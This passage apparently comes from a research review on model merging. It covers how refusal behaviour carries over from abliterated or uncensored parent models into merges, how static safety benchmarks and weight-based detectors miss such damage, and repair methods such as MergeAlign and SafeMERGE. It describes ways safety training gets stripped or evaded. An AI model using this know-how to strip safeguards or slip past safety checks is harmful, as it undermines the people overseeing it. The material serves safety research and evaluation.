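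Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, measured the effect across 120 merges. Their benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench, starts from three safety-trained models: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They merged two skills into each model, in separate merges. The first skill came from a fine-tune on mathematics problems, with nothing harmful in the data. The second came from a public "abliterated" version of the model, whose maker had edited the weights to remove the internal direction that triggers refusal. They merged each skill using four methods, with five coefficients for each method.

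Each merged model received 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, once each. Two classifiers, HarmBench's own and Llama Guard 3, checked every answer, and an attack counted as successful only if both classified the answer as harmful. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the four methods.

| Model and added skill | No merge | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
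| Qwen, mathematics | 20 | 17 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen, uncensored | 20 | 26 | 33 | 47 | 58 | 61 |
| Llama, mathematics | 17 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama, uncensored | 17 | 19 | 24 | 30 | 39 | 54 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 48 | 51 | 61 | 65 | 66 | 65 |
| Mistral, uncensored | 48 | 51 | 57 | 60 | 62 | 64 |

Each merge contains only one task vector, so task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. The last column is therefore close to the parent's own score, and each row shows how the score changes between the base model and the fine-tuned model.

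On Qwen, the uncensored parent's behaviour passed on roughly in proportion to the coefficient. On Llama, it rose more slowly at first, and the last step added 15 points. A capability test would not have revealed this change. At a coefficient of 0.6, the uncensored Qwen merge made by task arithmetic solved 80% of GSM8K problems, the same as the original model, but its attack success rate had risen from 20% to 46%.

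On Mistral, the mathematics skill did as much damage as the uncensored one. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's weak safety training, which they think almost any change can erode. The damage comes from the fine-tuning, since the mathematics parent already had a rate of about 65% before merging. Merging it at a coefficient of only 0.4 was enough to pass on most of this defect.

The four methods gave results within 3.5 points of each other. Ma and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the task vector, not the merging algorithm. This is true of their experiment, but the methods have little room to differ when there is only one task vector. TIES has no sign conflicts to resolve, and a weighted average of a model and its fine-tuned version is the same formula as task arithmetic. When Kozodoi and colleagues merged five parents, the choice of method strongly affected refusals.

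Ma and colleagues also merged other parents into Qwen at a coefficient of 0.6. One parent, which had lost its refusals through further training instead of abliteration, had an attack success rate of 63%. Its merge had a rate of 47%, almost the same as the merge in the table. Another abliterated parent had a rate of 68%, but its merge had a rate of 62%. Two parents that look similarly unsafe on their own can therefore pass on quite different amounts of the defect. Merging in harmless parents also raised the rate somewhat, from 20% to 24% for a programming skill and to 28% for an ordinary instruction-following fine-tune.

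### Why mathematics seemed to make models safer

The oddest result in the table is that a mathematics skill made Qwen and Llama comply with fewer harmful requests. Ma and colleagues investigated and concluded that the drop was largely an artefact of the judging.

Some HarmBench requests ask for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics or passages from books. The official scoring checks whether the answer closely matches the real text. Ma and colleagues used their two classifiers for these requests too, and classifiers cannot easily distinguish real lyrics from invented ones. Both may flag an invented verse in the style of a famous song as a violation, even though it reproduces nothing. If the mathematics merge attempts fewer such verses, its attack success rate falls without any change in how it handles dangerous requests.

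They rescored the 13 copyright requests in a random subset of 50. The two classifiers had counted 21% of the copyright answers as successful attacks, but the official check counted none, for either the original models or the mathematics merges.

The judges made mistakes on other requests too. Ma and colleagues labelled 100 answers by hand and agreed with the two-judge rule on 84. Errors of this size matter little when a rate rises from 20% to 61%, but they make a fall from 20% to 9% hard to interpret, especially when one type of request accounts for much of it. A low rate on fixed requests is also weak evidence of resistance to persistent attackers, since adaptive attacks broke many of the merges that looked safe here.

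### Refusal that overwrites recognition

A merged model can also refuse well because it has lost a more delicate safety skill. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. One learned to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. A developer might want both skills in one model so that it could recognise how dangerous a request is and refuse the worst ones.

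They merged the two with equal weights. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Harm level correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusing parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Merging preserved refusal almost intact but lost the ability to grade. Random guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time, so a score of 0.6% suggests that the model no longer attempts the task. The merges also inherited a tendency to refuse harmless requests from the refusing parent, which refused about a quarter of them. Testing only resistance to jailbreaks would show a large improvement over the original Gemma and miss both problems.

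The task vectors for the two skills were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so the skills did not pull the weights in opposite directions. But the refusing parent was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading parent on about 9,000, and the refusal task vector was four to five times as large in every layer. When two changes to a weight have opposite signs, TIES keeps the sign of the larger change. It kept the refusing parent's sign in 73.5% of these conflicts.

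To test this explanation, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing parent on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. If size were the only cause, grading should have recovered. Only the DARE-TIES merge improved, and only slightly. It graded 20.0% of requests correctly but refused just 29.2% of jailbreaks. Grading stayed at 10.5% with the plain average and 0.4% with TIES. The retrained parent was also worse at refusing, so the experiment changed two things at once. Choudhary and colleagues suggest merging the original parents after scaling their task vectors to the same size.

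Grading may also have been lost because the plain average halves both task vectors, whatever their size, and grading may not work at half strength. If so, grading needs a weight above 0.5, and the refusing parent did not destroy it. Merging the grading parent with the unmodified Gemma at equal weights would settle this, because it would halve the same task vector without any refusal training.

Choudhary and colleagues also examined attention heads, the small units that fetch information from earlier in the text. Gemma 3 1B has 104 of them. They searched each model for a minimal set of heads that would preserve its performance. The grading parent needed 76 heads and the refusing parent 63, with 46 in common. Every merged model still relied on about half or more of the grading parent's 76 heads, but none could grade. An examiner who found those heads in use might wrongly conclude that the skill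 had survived.

The merges also relied on four to eight heads that neither parent had needed. This may be another property that arises only in the combined model, though it concerns how the model works internally rather than what it can do. The evidence is weak because different sets of heads may support the same performance, and the search finds only one of them.

### A case where safety scores survived

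Other merges preserved safety-related traits well. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) adapted Google's Gemma 3 to Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and to Māori. They started from the pre-trained model, which hadn't yet had Google's instruction and safety training, and trained it further on text and then on instructions in each language. The resulting expert models were good at their own language but did worse in many others and scored poorly on bias and toxicity.

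Zamir and colleagues then merged each expert with Google's instruction-tuned Gemma. Both come from the same pre-trained model, so the merge is ordinary task arithmetic, with a coefficient α for the instruction-tuned model's task vector and β for the expert's. They varied β, keeping α + β = 1. The 4-billion-parameter model's average Chichewa score rose from 36.9 at β = 0 to a peak of 51.7 at β = 0.7, while its English score began to decline beyond β = 0.3. They chose β = 0.6 (α = 0.4) as the best compromise for Chichewa.

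Merging with a coefficient of 0.4 restored more of the lost bias and toxicity scores than the coefficient would suggest. On ToxiGen, a test built around toxic statements about groups of people, the instruction-tuned Gemma scored 81.5, the Chichewa expert 42.5 and the merge 77.6, so the merge recovered about 90% of the loss. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it recovered about half. On a third test, 0.35% of Gemma's continuations were toxic, compared with 4.79% of the expert's and 1.44% of the merge's. The 12-billion-parameter merges matched or slightly exceeded the original Gemma on ToxiGen and BBQ.

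All three tests were in English, and none measured whether the model would help with a harmful request. Zamir and colleagues say that merging is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages. The model could therefore behave in ways that these scores do not cover when someone uses it in Chichewa.

### MergeAlign

The same arithmetic can serve as a deliberate safety repair. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, call their version MergeAlign. They start from a specialist model that has had no safety training or has lost it, and use a general-purpose sibling that refuses harmful requests. Write θ for their common pre-trained model, τ_d for the specialist's task vector and τ_a for the safe sibling's. Then

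merged = θ + τ_d + τ_a

Both coefficients are 1, and Thakkar and colleagues found that lower ones made the results worse.

They applied this to medical and financial versions of Llama 3 8B, with Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 as the safe sibling. The domain score is the average of five benchmarks for each field. The two safety columns show the percentage of safe answers to 3,021 prompts from the BeaverTails collection and to 659 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

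| Model | Domain score | BeaverTails | Provoking prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical specialist | 61.4 | 67.8 | 29.7 |
| Medical specialist after MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 | 98.3 |
| Financial specialist | 74.5 | 79.7 | 53.0 |
| Financial specialist after MergeAlign | 74.1 | 99.7 | 97.9 |

The merged models were about as safe on these prompts as Meta's own models, which gave 99.3% and 98.8% safe answers. They lost less than half a point on average in each field, and the merge took three to four minutes on one graphics card. Scores on individual tasks changed more. The financial model lost seven points on conversational questions about financial reports and five on recognising names, but gained nine on judging the sentiment of financial phrases. A company that bought the model for one of these tasks would care more about its score on that task than about the average.

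MergeAlign also did better than the safety training that Thakkar and colleagues tried. Training all the weights of the medical specialist on human preferences raised its BeaverTails score to 89.6% but lowered its domain score to 58.6. However, this training used only about 7,000 examples, whereas the alignment vector contains the effect of all the instruction and safety training that Meta gave Llama 3. The comparison therefore shows how useful it is to borrow Meta's training, but it doesn't show that merging is better than training of the same quality.

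This success seems to conflict with the finding that one unsafe parent makes the merged model unsafe. One likely explanation is that the medical and financial specialists were unsafe mainly because nobody had trained them to refuse. Their task vectors would not be expected to counteract refusal, so adding the alignment vector could supply the missing behavior. An abliterated parent's task vector, by contrast, consists of the change that removes refusal.

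MergeAlign does not work for every specialist model. With models from the Qwen2.5 family, it made a programming model safer with little loss of performance, but it made a mathematics model worse at mathematics and less safe. Randomly dropping half of the entries in the task vectors, as in DARE, did not solve the problem. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning may be especially sensitive to changes in the weights. That can't be a general rule, because the Japanese mathematics merge worked well, and they did not identify what makes this pair of parents incompatible.

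The safety figures come from static tests with general harmful prompts. They don't show how the medical model responds to harmful requests that require medical expertise, where a specialist model could do more damage than a general one.

### SafeMERGE

MergeAlign changes every layer, whereas *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) tries to repair only the layers that need it. The method is for developers who fine-tune a safe model on a harmless task and find that it has become less safe. It assumes they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small matrices for each layer, whose product is the layer's update, ΔW.

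The developer first trains a second LoRA model on examples of harmful requests with safe answers. Djuhera and colleagues used between 100 and 2,500 examples, and the same safe model can serve for many tasks. The method then goes through the layers one at a time:

1. Subtract the layer's weights before safety training from its weights after it. The difference, V, shows how safety training changed the layer. In practice, Djuhera and colleagues subtracted the pre-trained model from the public chat or instruction-tuned model, so V includes everything else that this training changed.
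2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. Multiplying an update by C keeps mainly the part that lies along the directions in V.
3. Compute ρ, the cosine similarity between the task update ΔW and CΔW. It is close to 1 if the update already lies along those directions and close to 0 if it lies outside them.
4. If ρ is below a threshold, replace the update with a blend, αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, where ΔW_safe is the safe model's update for the same layer. Otherwise, leave the layer alone.

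If safety training changed only the first weight of a two-weight layer, V could be (1, 0). If fine-tuning then produces the update (3, 4), multiplying it by C removes the second entry and leaves (3, 0). The cosine between these two vectors is 0.6, which is below a threshold of 0.7, so the layer counts as unsafe. If the safe model's update is (5, 0) and α = 0.7, the new update is 0.7 × (3, 4) + 0.3 × (5, 0) = (3.6, 2.8), which is closer to the safety direction than (3, 4) is.

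The formula can't distinguish an update that follows the safety direction from one that opposes it. An update of (−3, 4) moves the first weight against the change that safety training made, yet it also gets a cosine of 0.6, because C turns it into (−3, 0) and the two minus signs cancel. An update of (−3, 0) would get a perfect 1. Djuhera and colleagues say the threshold catches updates that are orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction, but ρ as they define it can detect only the orthogonal ones. This may matter little after harmless fine-tuning, which isn't aimed at undoing safety training, but it would matter for an abliterated parent.

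The method was tested on four models and blended about 30 LoRA layers in each. The best thresholds were typically between 0.6 and 0.8. The table gives the results, as percentages, after fine-tuning on GSM8K mathematics problems. The harmful answers are responses to DirectHarm, a fixed list of harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, repaired | Maths, fine-tuned | Maths, repaired |
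|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

Three of the four repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than the originals, and the largest drop in mathematics scores was 0.4 points. Results on a medical question-answering task were similar. A related method that subtracts an unsafe model's task vector sometimes reduced performance much more. On the medical task, it lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 72.6% to 57.1%, while SafeMERGE lowered it only to 72.2%.

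How the method selects layers also matters. When Djuhera and colleagues chose them by the distance between updates instead of by cosine similarity, Llama 3.1 solved only 42.1% of the mathematics problems and gave harmful answers more often (17.4%). A large update isn't necessarily unsafe, and reducing it by blending can remove the skill the developer wanted.

As with MergeAlign, the safety evidence for SafeMERGE comes from static tests judged by a classifier. Djuhera and colleagues saw the same trends with a second classifier, but they deliberately left out jailbreaks. Ma and colleagues later included SafeMERGE in a comparison on their uncensored Qwen merge, and report that it reduced the static attack success rate from 46% to about 17%. However, their version removes a layer's update when a large share of it lies inside a set of refusal directions, whereas the original method blends in the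 safe model when the update lies mostly outside the safety directions. Their result supports the general idea of repairing selected layers, but it is not an independent test of SafeMERGE as published.

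## How far behaviour can be predicted before merging

All the inheritance results above came from building a merge and then testing it. A developer with twelve fine-tuned versions of one base model could merge two or more of them in 4,083 different combinations, even before choosing a method or coefficients, and would benefit from knowing in advance which ones are worth building. *Predictability* is how well someone can forecast a merged model's behaviour from its parents and its recipe before testing it.

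A developer might want to forecast whether a merge will function at all, how well it will score on a benchmark, and whether a particular behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, will survive. Predicting one of these correctly doesn't guarantee predicting the others. The uncensored Qwen merge functioned and kept its mathematics score, but it complied with more than twice as many harmful requests as the original. In the DeepSeek merges, reasoning scores rose smoothly with R1's share, while the closing marker appeared abruptly near the halfway point.

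### Whether the merge will function

A shared base model is still the best sign that a merge will work. Among models that share one, the main warning sign is that fine-tuning or merging has moved the weights very far. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) derives a penalty that grows with the square of the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. According to this theory, a merge can fail even when each parent has learned its own task well. In the paper's experiments with ResNet-18, a small image classifier, every merge of models fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.01 collapsed completely.

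Hitit and colleagues saw a milder version of this in language models. Two of the merging methods they tested, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, moved the merged weights a distance of 100 to over 300 from the base model, while task arithmetic and TIES generally stayed below 50. Accuracy fell most where the weights had moved furthest. But distance only helps to spot extreme cases, since Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between distance and loss barrier among ordinary fine-tuned language models.

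Predicting whether a merge will produce nonsense is the easiest of the three forecasts and the least valuable, because testers can see the failure within a few of the merged model's answers.

### How often ordinary merges beat their base model

Knowing how merges usually score helps in predicting how a particular one will. The best source of these base rates is the study by Hitit and colleagues, because they used models that other people had uploaded for their own purposes. They took twelve fine-tuned versions of each of four base models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. The Llama 3.2 3B versions included mathematics and coding models, and one for evaluating offers on the television show *Shark Tank*.

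For each base model, they drew fifteen random sets of two, four, six, eight and ten versions, and merged each set with every method. They also merged all twelve versions. They averaged each model's accuracy over sixteen benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each table cell gives the share of merges that beat the base model, followed by the average change in accuracy in percentage points. The last three methods break the weight changes into their main directions and adjust those directions when merging.

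| Method | 2 parents | 4 parents | 6 parents | 10 parents | 12 parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49%, −0.02 | 88%, +0.50 | 100%, +0.74 | 100%, +0.93 | 100%, +1.02 |
| TIES | 78%, +0.11 | 85%, +0.14 | 87%, +0.18 | 80%, +0.17 | 75%, +0.13 |
| Model Stock | 53%, +0.02 | 77%, +0.06 | 82%, +0.09 | 80%, +0.11 | 100%, +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 23%, −4.52 | 58%, −2.55 | 63%, −0.37 | 98%, +0.89 | 100%, +1.07 |
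| TSV-Merge | 22%, −1.41 | 22%, −1.75 | 8%, −2.04 | 7%, −2.14 | 0%, −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33%, −0.47 | 30%, −1.23 | 12%, −1.97 | 0%, −3.73 | 0%, −5.36 |

Task-arithmetic merges of two parents beat their base model about half the time. The rate also depended on the base model, ranging from 20% for Llama 3.2 3B to 67% for Qwen3 8B. With six or more parents, every task-arithmetic merge beat its base, but the average gain was about one point or less. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned versions beat their base on these benchmarks, so merging several of them did better than picking one at random.

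The 100% figures are less certain than they look. Any two sets of ten drawn from the same twelve models share at least eight members, so the fifteen merges of ten models are close to one merge repeated fifteen times. The last column has only one merge for each base model. The figures do show that merging a large, varied set of fine-tunes from these four bases with task arithmetic is unlikely to worsen the average score.

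Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best individual model for three of the four base models. Their table for this comparison can't be right, because it shows 75% of the individual Qwen3 4B models scoring higher than the supposed best one, and at least 17% for every base model. The reference model was evidently not the best, so it is unclear how often a merge beats its strongest parent. A developer who already has a good parent model needs that comparison more than a comparison with the base model.

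The gains may be so small partly because the merges mix unrelated goals. When Hitit and colleagues merged only mathematics and medical models, the joint model did almost as well on each subject as a merge of that subject's models alone. Results from models picked at random from a public collection may therefore underestimate the gains from merging parents chosen for clearly separate skills.

These base rates do not measure safety. Each of the four collections contained at least one abliterated model, so every twelve-model merge had a parent whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals. None of the sixteen benchmarks tests refusal, so a merge could count as a success in the table while complying with requests that its base model would refuse.

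### Scaling laws for merging

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, proposed one for merging. For a base model with N parameters and k merged experts (fine-tuned specialists), the average loss is

E[L] = L\* + B·N^(−β) + A₀·N^(−γ)/(k + b)

The first two terms add up to a floor that the loss approaches as the number of experts grows, and larger models have a lower floor. The third term is the excess above that floor, which shrinks as experts are added and is smaller in larger models. The remaining letters are constants estimated from the data, and b is usually small.

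The excess loss falls as 1/k because merging averages the experts' task vectors. Suppose these vectors are independent, with a common mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how much their components vary, separately and together. The average of k of them has the same mean, but its covariance is Σ/k. Wang and colleagues approximate the loss near the base model by its slope and its curvature H. Under this approximation, the variation raises the average loss by ½·Tr(HΣ)/k, where the trace Tr adds up the curvature in each direction weighted by the variation in that direction. Doubling the number of experts therefore halves this excess loss. The derivation assumes equal weights, so it doesn't cover the unequal coefficients that an evolutionary search finds.

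To test the formula, Wang and colleagues trained nine experts at each of seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Five experts covered branches of mathematics, three covered sciences and one covered code. They produced 10,866 merged models using four methods (averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE). The formula fitted the average losses with an R² above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Most of the improvement came from the first five or six experts, and the methods differed less in larger models.

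For a given base model, the formula has three unknowns: the floor, the size of the excess and b. Wang and colleagues therefore propose measuring three points and predicting the rest of the curve from them. For example, if merges of one, two and four experts have average losses of 0.62, 0.56 and 0.53, the curve is 0.50 + 0.12/k, and the forecast for eight experts is 0.515. The developer can then decide whether a 0.015 reduction in loss is worth training four more experts.

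The same shape fits the accuracy of publicly available models surprisingly well. In Hitit and colleagues' data, task arithmetic changed accuracy from the base by an average of −1.11 points with one model and −0.02 with two. If the shortfall shrinks as 1/k, where k is the number of parents, those two numbers give forecasts of +0.53 for four parents, +0.71 for six and +0.89 for twelve. The measured values were +0.50, +0.74 and +1.02. This check is informal and uses averages over four base models, but Hitit and colleagues' twelve parents were far more varied than Wang and colleagues' experts.

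However, the law predicts the average over all possible sets of k experts, so it gives the same forecast for merging algebra with code as for merging biology with chemistry. Wang and colleagues found considerable variation between individual sets, and they modelled the average because it was smooth. They report that this variation shrinks as k grows, but some of the shrinkage is inevitable in a pool of nine experts, because there's only one way to choose all nine. The high R² is also partly due to the range of model sizes, since any curve that captures the difference between a 0.5-billion and a 72-billion-parameter model will explain much of the variance.

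Loss is also an average over tokens. Wang and colleagues measured it on 30 million tokens of held-out text per domain. A merged model could stop refusing requests without changing this loss, since none of the nine domains involves refusals.

### Why some models merge better than others

A developer choosing between particular parent models needs a forecast for those models, not an average over many. *Mergeability* is the tendency of a model, or a pair of models, to keep its skills when merged. Two groups studied its causes and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

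In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that how well two models merge depends on both the models and the merging method. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, separately for twenty classification tasks, such as recognising traffic signs or types of food, and merged the resulting models in all 190 possible pairs. For each pair, they tried to predict the merged model's accuracy on each task divided by that of the model fine-tuned for that task, averaged over the two tasks.

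Before merging, they computed 28 measures of how alike the two models were. Some compared the task vectors, others the models' internal activity on the same images, and others the gradients of their losses. They combined the measures into one score, with a coefficient for each. To test the score, they set aside every pair containing one task, fitted the coefficients on the remaining pairs, and correlated the predicted and actual results for the 19 pairs set aside. They repeated this for each task. The table gives the average correlations for two versions of the image model.

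| Merging method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Weight averaging | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| TSV-Merge | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| TIES | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| DARE | 0.60 | 0.68 |

A predictor whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes explains 36% (0.6²) of their variance. If guessing the average for every pair gave a typical error of 10 points, this predictor would reduce it only to 8 (10 × √(1 − 0.36)). It's more useful for ranking. Given two candidate pairs, the one with the higher predicted score would turn out better about 70% of the time, assuming predicted and actual scores both follow bell curves. Zhou and colleagues built their score for ranking, and when they fitted it to exact accuracies instead, the average correlation dropped to about 0.15.

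No single measure was a good predictor for all five methods. The angle between two task vectors, which takes little compute to calculate and often appears in explanations of merging, had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the outcome for every method. Gradients were the most useful group of measures, and removing them lowered the average correlation by 0.13 to 0.15. Computing them requires some example data from each task (ten images per task in this study), so a developer who has only the weights can't do it.

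The most informative measures also differed by method. Similarity between the models' internal activity, measured as a dot product, had a correlation of 0.57 with success under TSV-Merge but −0.08 under TIES. Weight averaging, TSV-Merge and DARE had the same top five measures, while task arithmetic and TIES shared a different five. For two parents, weight averaging is task arithmetic with both coefficients set to 0.5, so the difference between these two methods' top measures must come from the choice of coefficient. A forecast therefore has to be based on the complete merging recipe, including the coefficients.

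Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, found instead that mergeability depends mainly on the individual update. They studied LoRA updates to language models and defined an update's mergeability as how well its skill survives, on average, when it is merged with random sets of other updates.

In their main experiment, they taught Llama 3.2 3B one fact at a time. They began with 1,931 multiple-choice questions about people, places and other entities, and kept the 824 that the model got wrong. For each question, they trained a separate LoRA update on the relevant Wikipedia page, and 639 of these updates corrected the answer. They then merged each successful update repeatedly with 50 others and checked whether the corrected answer survived. Some corrections survived every merge and others survived none, a much wider spread than chance would produce if all updates were equally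 robust.

The best predictor was how close the original model had been to the right answer. If it gave the wrong answer a probability of 40% and the right one 35%, even a weakened update may be enough to make the right answer more likely than the wrong one. If the probabilities were 80% and 2%, an update that works on its own may be too weak once it is merged with 50 others. The size of the update had almost no predictive value, with a correlation of about 0.1.

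Rahamim and colleagues report the same pattern for 81 larger tasks on Mistral 7B. This result is weaker evidence, because the way mergeability was measured partly creates the link. Every update in this experiment had at least 99% accuracy on its own task, and its mergeability was the merged model's accuracy on that task. Even if merging erased an update completely, its mergeability would be 90% if the original model had scored 90% on the task, but only 10% if the original model had scored 10%. The experiment with single facts mostly avoids this problem, because the original model got all those questions wrong.

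To test whether an update's partners affect how well it merges, Rahamim and colleagues took updates that had survived every merge and combined them with groups of more and less mergeable partners. The updates did about equally well in every group. But they were the most robust in the collection, so they would be expected to do well with any partner. The test doesn't show whether an update that survives half of its merges does so at random or because it suits some partners and not others.

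The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The outcome of a merge can depend both on how robust each model is and on how well the two suit each other. Rahamim and colleagues averaged over many random partners, which cancels out most of the second effect, so their score would look like a property of the update even if partners mattered a lot. Zhou and colleagues' test can't separate the effects either. In each round, all 19 pairs contain the same held-out model, so the measures only have to predict differences among its partners. Those predictions could reflect how well each partner suits the held-out model or how well it merges with models in general.

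The evidence on the merging method favours Zhou and colleagues. Rahamim and colleagues' own scores shifted when they changed the method, and plain averaging produced the most updates that survived every merge. The question about partners is still open. Someone could settle it by merging every pair from one set of models and checking how much of the variation remains after accounting for each model's own average. The two studies also used different kinds of model, image classifiers in one and language models in the other. Rahamim and colleagues reported similar trends when they replaced LoRA with full fine-tuning.

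Forecasts that are not accurate can still help a developer choose how to merge models. *SimMerge* (2026) describes a selector that uses the parents' similarity to choose between three merging methods: linear averaging, TIES and SLERP, which moves between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. The selector learned from models with 7 billion parameters and was then applied, without retraining, to three-way merges at 111 billion. The merges it chose scored on average 7.8% below the specialist for each task, compared with 12.4% to 14.5% below when the same method was always used. This is good evidence that similarity helps in choosing a method, even at a size where trying all three takes a lot of compute. A developer would still have to test the chosen merge to find out how much performance it had lost.

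### A safety warning from the weights alone

Forecasting whether refusals will survive is harder, because the parents' benchmark scores and descriptions may give no hint of a problem. Ma and colleagues tried to detect the danger from the weights, without using any prompts or harmful text. They estimate a *safety subspace*, a small set of directions in which changes to the weights affect refusal, and measure how much of a task vector lies inside it:

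1. Take the safety-trained model and subtract the weights of a public abliterated version of it. The difference shows what abliteration removed.
2. In each layer, find the k strongest output directions of that difference using singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into its main components. These directions span the safety subspace.
3. Project the candidate's task vector τ onto the subspace, and compute the share of its squared size that remains: overlap = ‖Pτ‖²/‖τ‖², where P is the projection.

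Suppose a layer's task vector is a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (4, 2), and the only safety direction is the one that controls the first row. The squared entries in the first row add up to 5 and those in the whole matrix to 25, so the overlap is 5/25 = 0.2.

The subspace seems to contain what the model needs in order to refuse. When Ma and colleagues removed just the strongest direction from Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate of attacks on it rose from 20% to 64%, while its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only a point each.

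The uncensored parents in Ma and colleagues' main experiment had an overlap of about 0.99, while fine-tunes for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law all scored about 0.001. An unrelated change would score roughly 0.001 by chance, because the subspace covers only a handful of several thousand directions. The high score is partly circular, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, because they had estimated the subspace from the same kind of abliteration. The low score for code is more informative because the code model was not used to build the subspace. Merging that model into Qwen had little effect on refusals, as the low overlap suggested.

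The method did much worse on uncensored models made by other people. Ma and colleagues tested six public versions of Qwen2.5 7B that their makers described as uncensored or abliterated. The attack success rates are for these models before merging.

| Public model | Overlap | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Huihui abliterated v2 (same recipe as the subspace) | 0.99 | 61% |
| Josiefied abliterated v2 | 0.32 | 68% |
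| Nerd Uncensored v1.0 | 0.29 | 67% |
| Josiefied abliterated v1 | 0.003 | 21% |
| Nerd Uncensored v1.1 | 0.002 | 42% |
| Orion Uncensored | 0.001 | 63% |

Orion, the parent that had lost its refusals through further training and passed on much of the damage when merged, has the same overlap as a harmless mathematics model. No threshold would work here, because any cut-off low enough to flag Orion would also flag the mathematics and medical models. The first Josiefied model has a slightly higher overlap than Orion but is almost as safe as the original Qwen.

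The signal also misses accidental damage. Merging the ordinary instruction-following fine-tune also made Qwen somewhat less safe, although its overlap was only 0.034. Ma and colleagues tried to predict the size of such changes from the overlap and three other weight measures, this time using attacks that adapt to the model. Across three base models and two skills, the predictions were no better than chance. They conclude that nobody should treat the overlap as a validated measure of how much safety a merge will lose.

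Overlap with the subspace can identify one method of removing refusals and help to undo it. Ma and colleagues removed the part of each task vector that lay inside the subspace before merging. For the uncensored parent with an overlap of 0.99, this cut the Qwen merge's attack success rate from 46% to 18%, about the original level. The rate fell from 62% to 42% for Josiefied v2, and only from 47% to 45% for Orion. The repair therefore worked to the extent that the damage lay in the removed directions.

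A developer who can run a parent model can more simply send it harmful requests directly, which Ma and colleagues say is the more sensitive test. This would have caught Orion at once, but the result still doesn't predict how the merge will behave, because parents with similar attack success rates passed on different amounts of the defect.

### Predictable mixtures or new models

Wang and colleagues, who forecast averages over many merges, describe merging as predictable. Zhou and colleagues forecast individual pairs and call it "highly unpredictable". Both descriptions fit their own data. In practice, someone who knows the parents' behaviour needs to know whether they can treat a merge as a mixture of the two or must treat it as an unknown model.

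Ma and colleagues measured attack success rates at different coefficients, which allows a rough test of prediction by interpolation. A straight line between the rate with no merge and the rate at a coefficient of 1 predicts the 24 results in between with an average error of about 4 percentage points. The largest error is 9 points, for the uncensored Llama merge at a coefficient of 0.6, where the line predicts 39% and the merges averaged 30%. This is accurate enough to reject a merge with a badly unsafe parent, but not to certify that a merge is within a few points of a safety limit.

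Those merges were an easy case, because each had only one task vector and the full-strength result was known. With two or more task vectors, the parents' scores can be very poor predictors of the merge's score. In the Gemma experiment, the parents' scores for grading harm averaged 39%, but the equal-weight merge scored 13%. Their scores for refusing jailbreaks averaged 44%, but the same merge scored 81%. Merges of the three Japanese mathematics parents scored from 4.4% to 52%, depending on the recipe.

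Simply averaging the parents' weights does not necessarily average their behaviour, because each layer transforms the output of the one before and the final answer depends on which token scores highest. Knowledge of the parents can still help a developer discard candidates with an unsafe parent or a very different training history, and decide which merges to try first. Building an 8-billion-parameter merge can take only minutes, as it did with MergeAlign, so at that size a developer who intends to release a model has little reason to rely on a prediction instead of testing the merged model.

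## Why a higher benchmark score does not establish reliable behaviour

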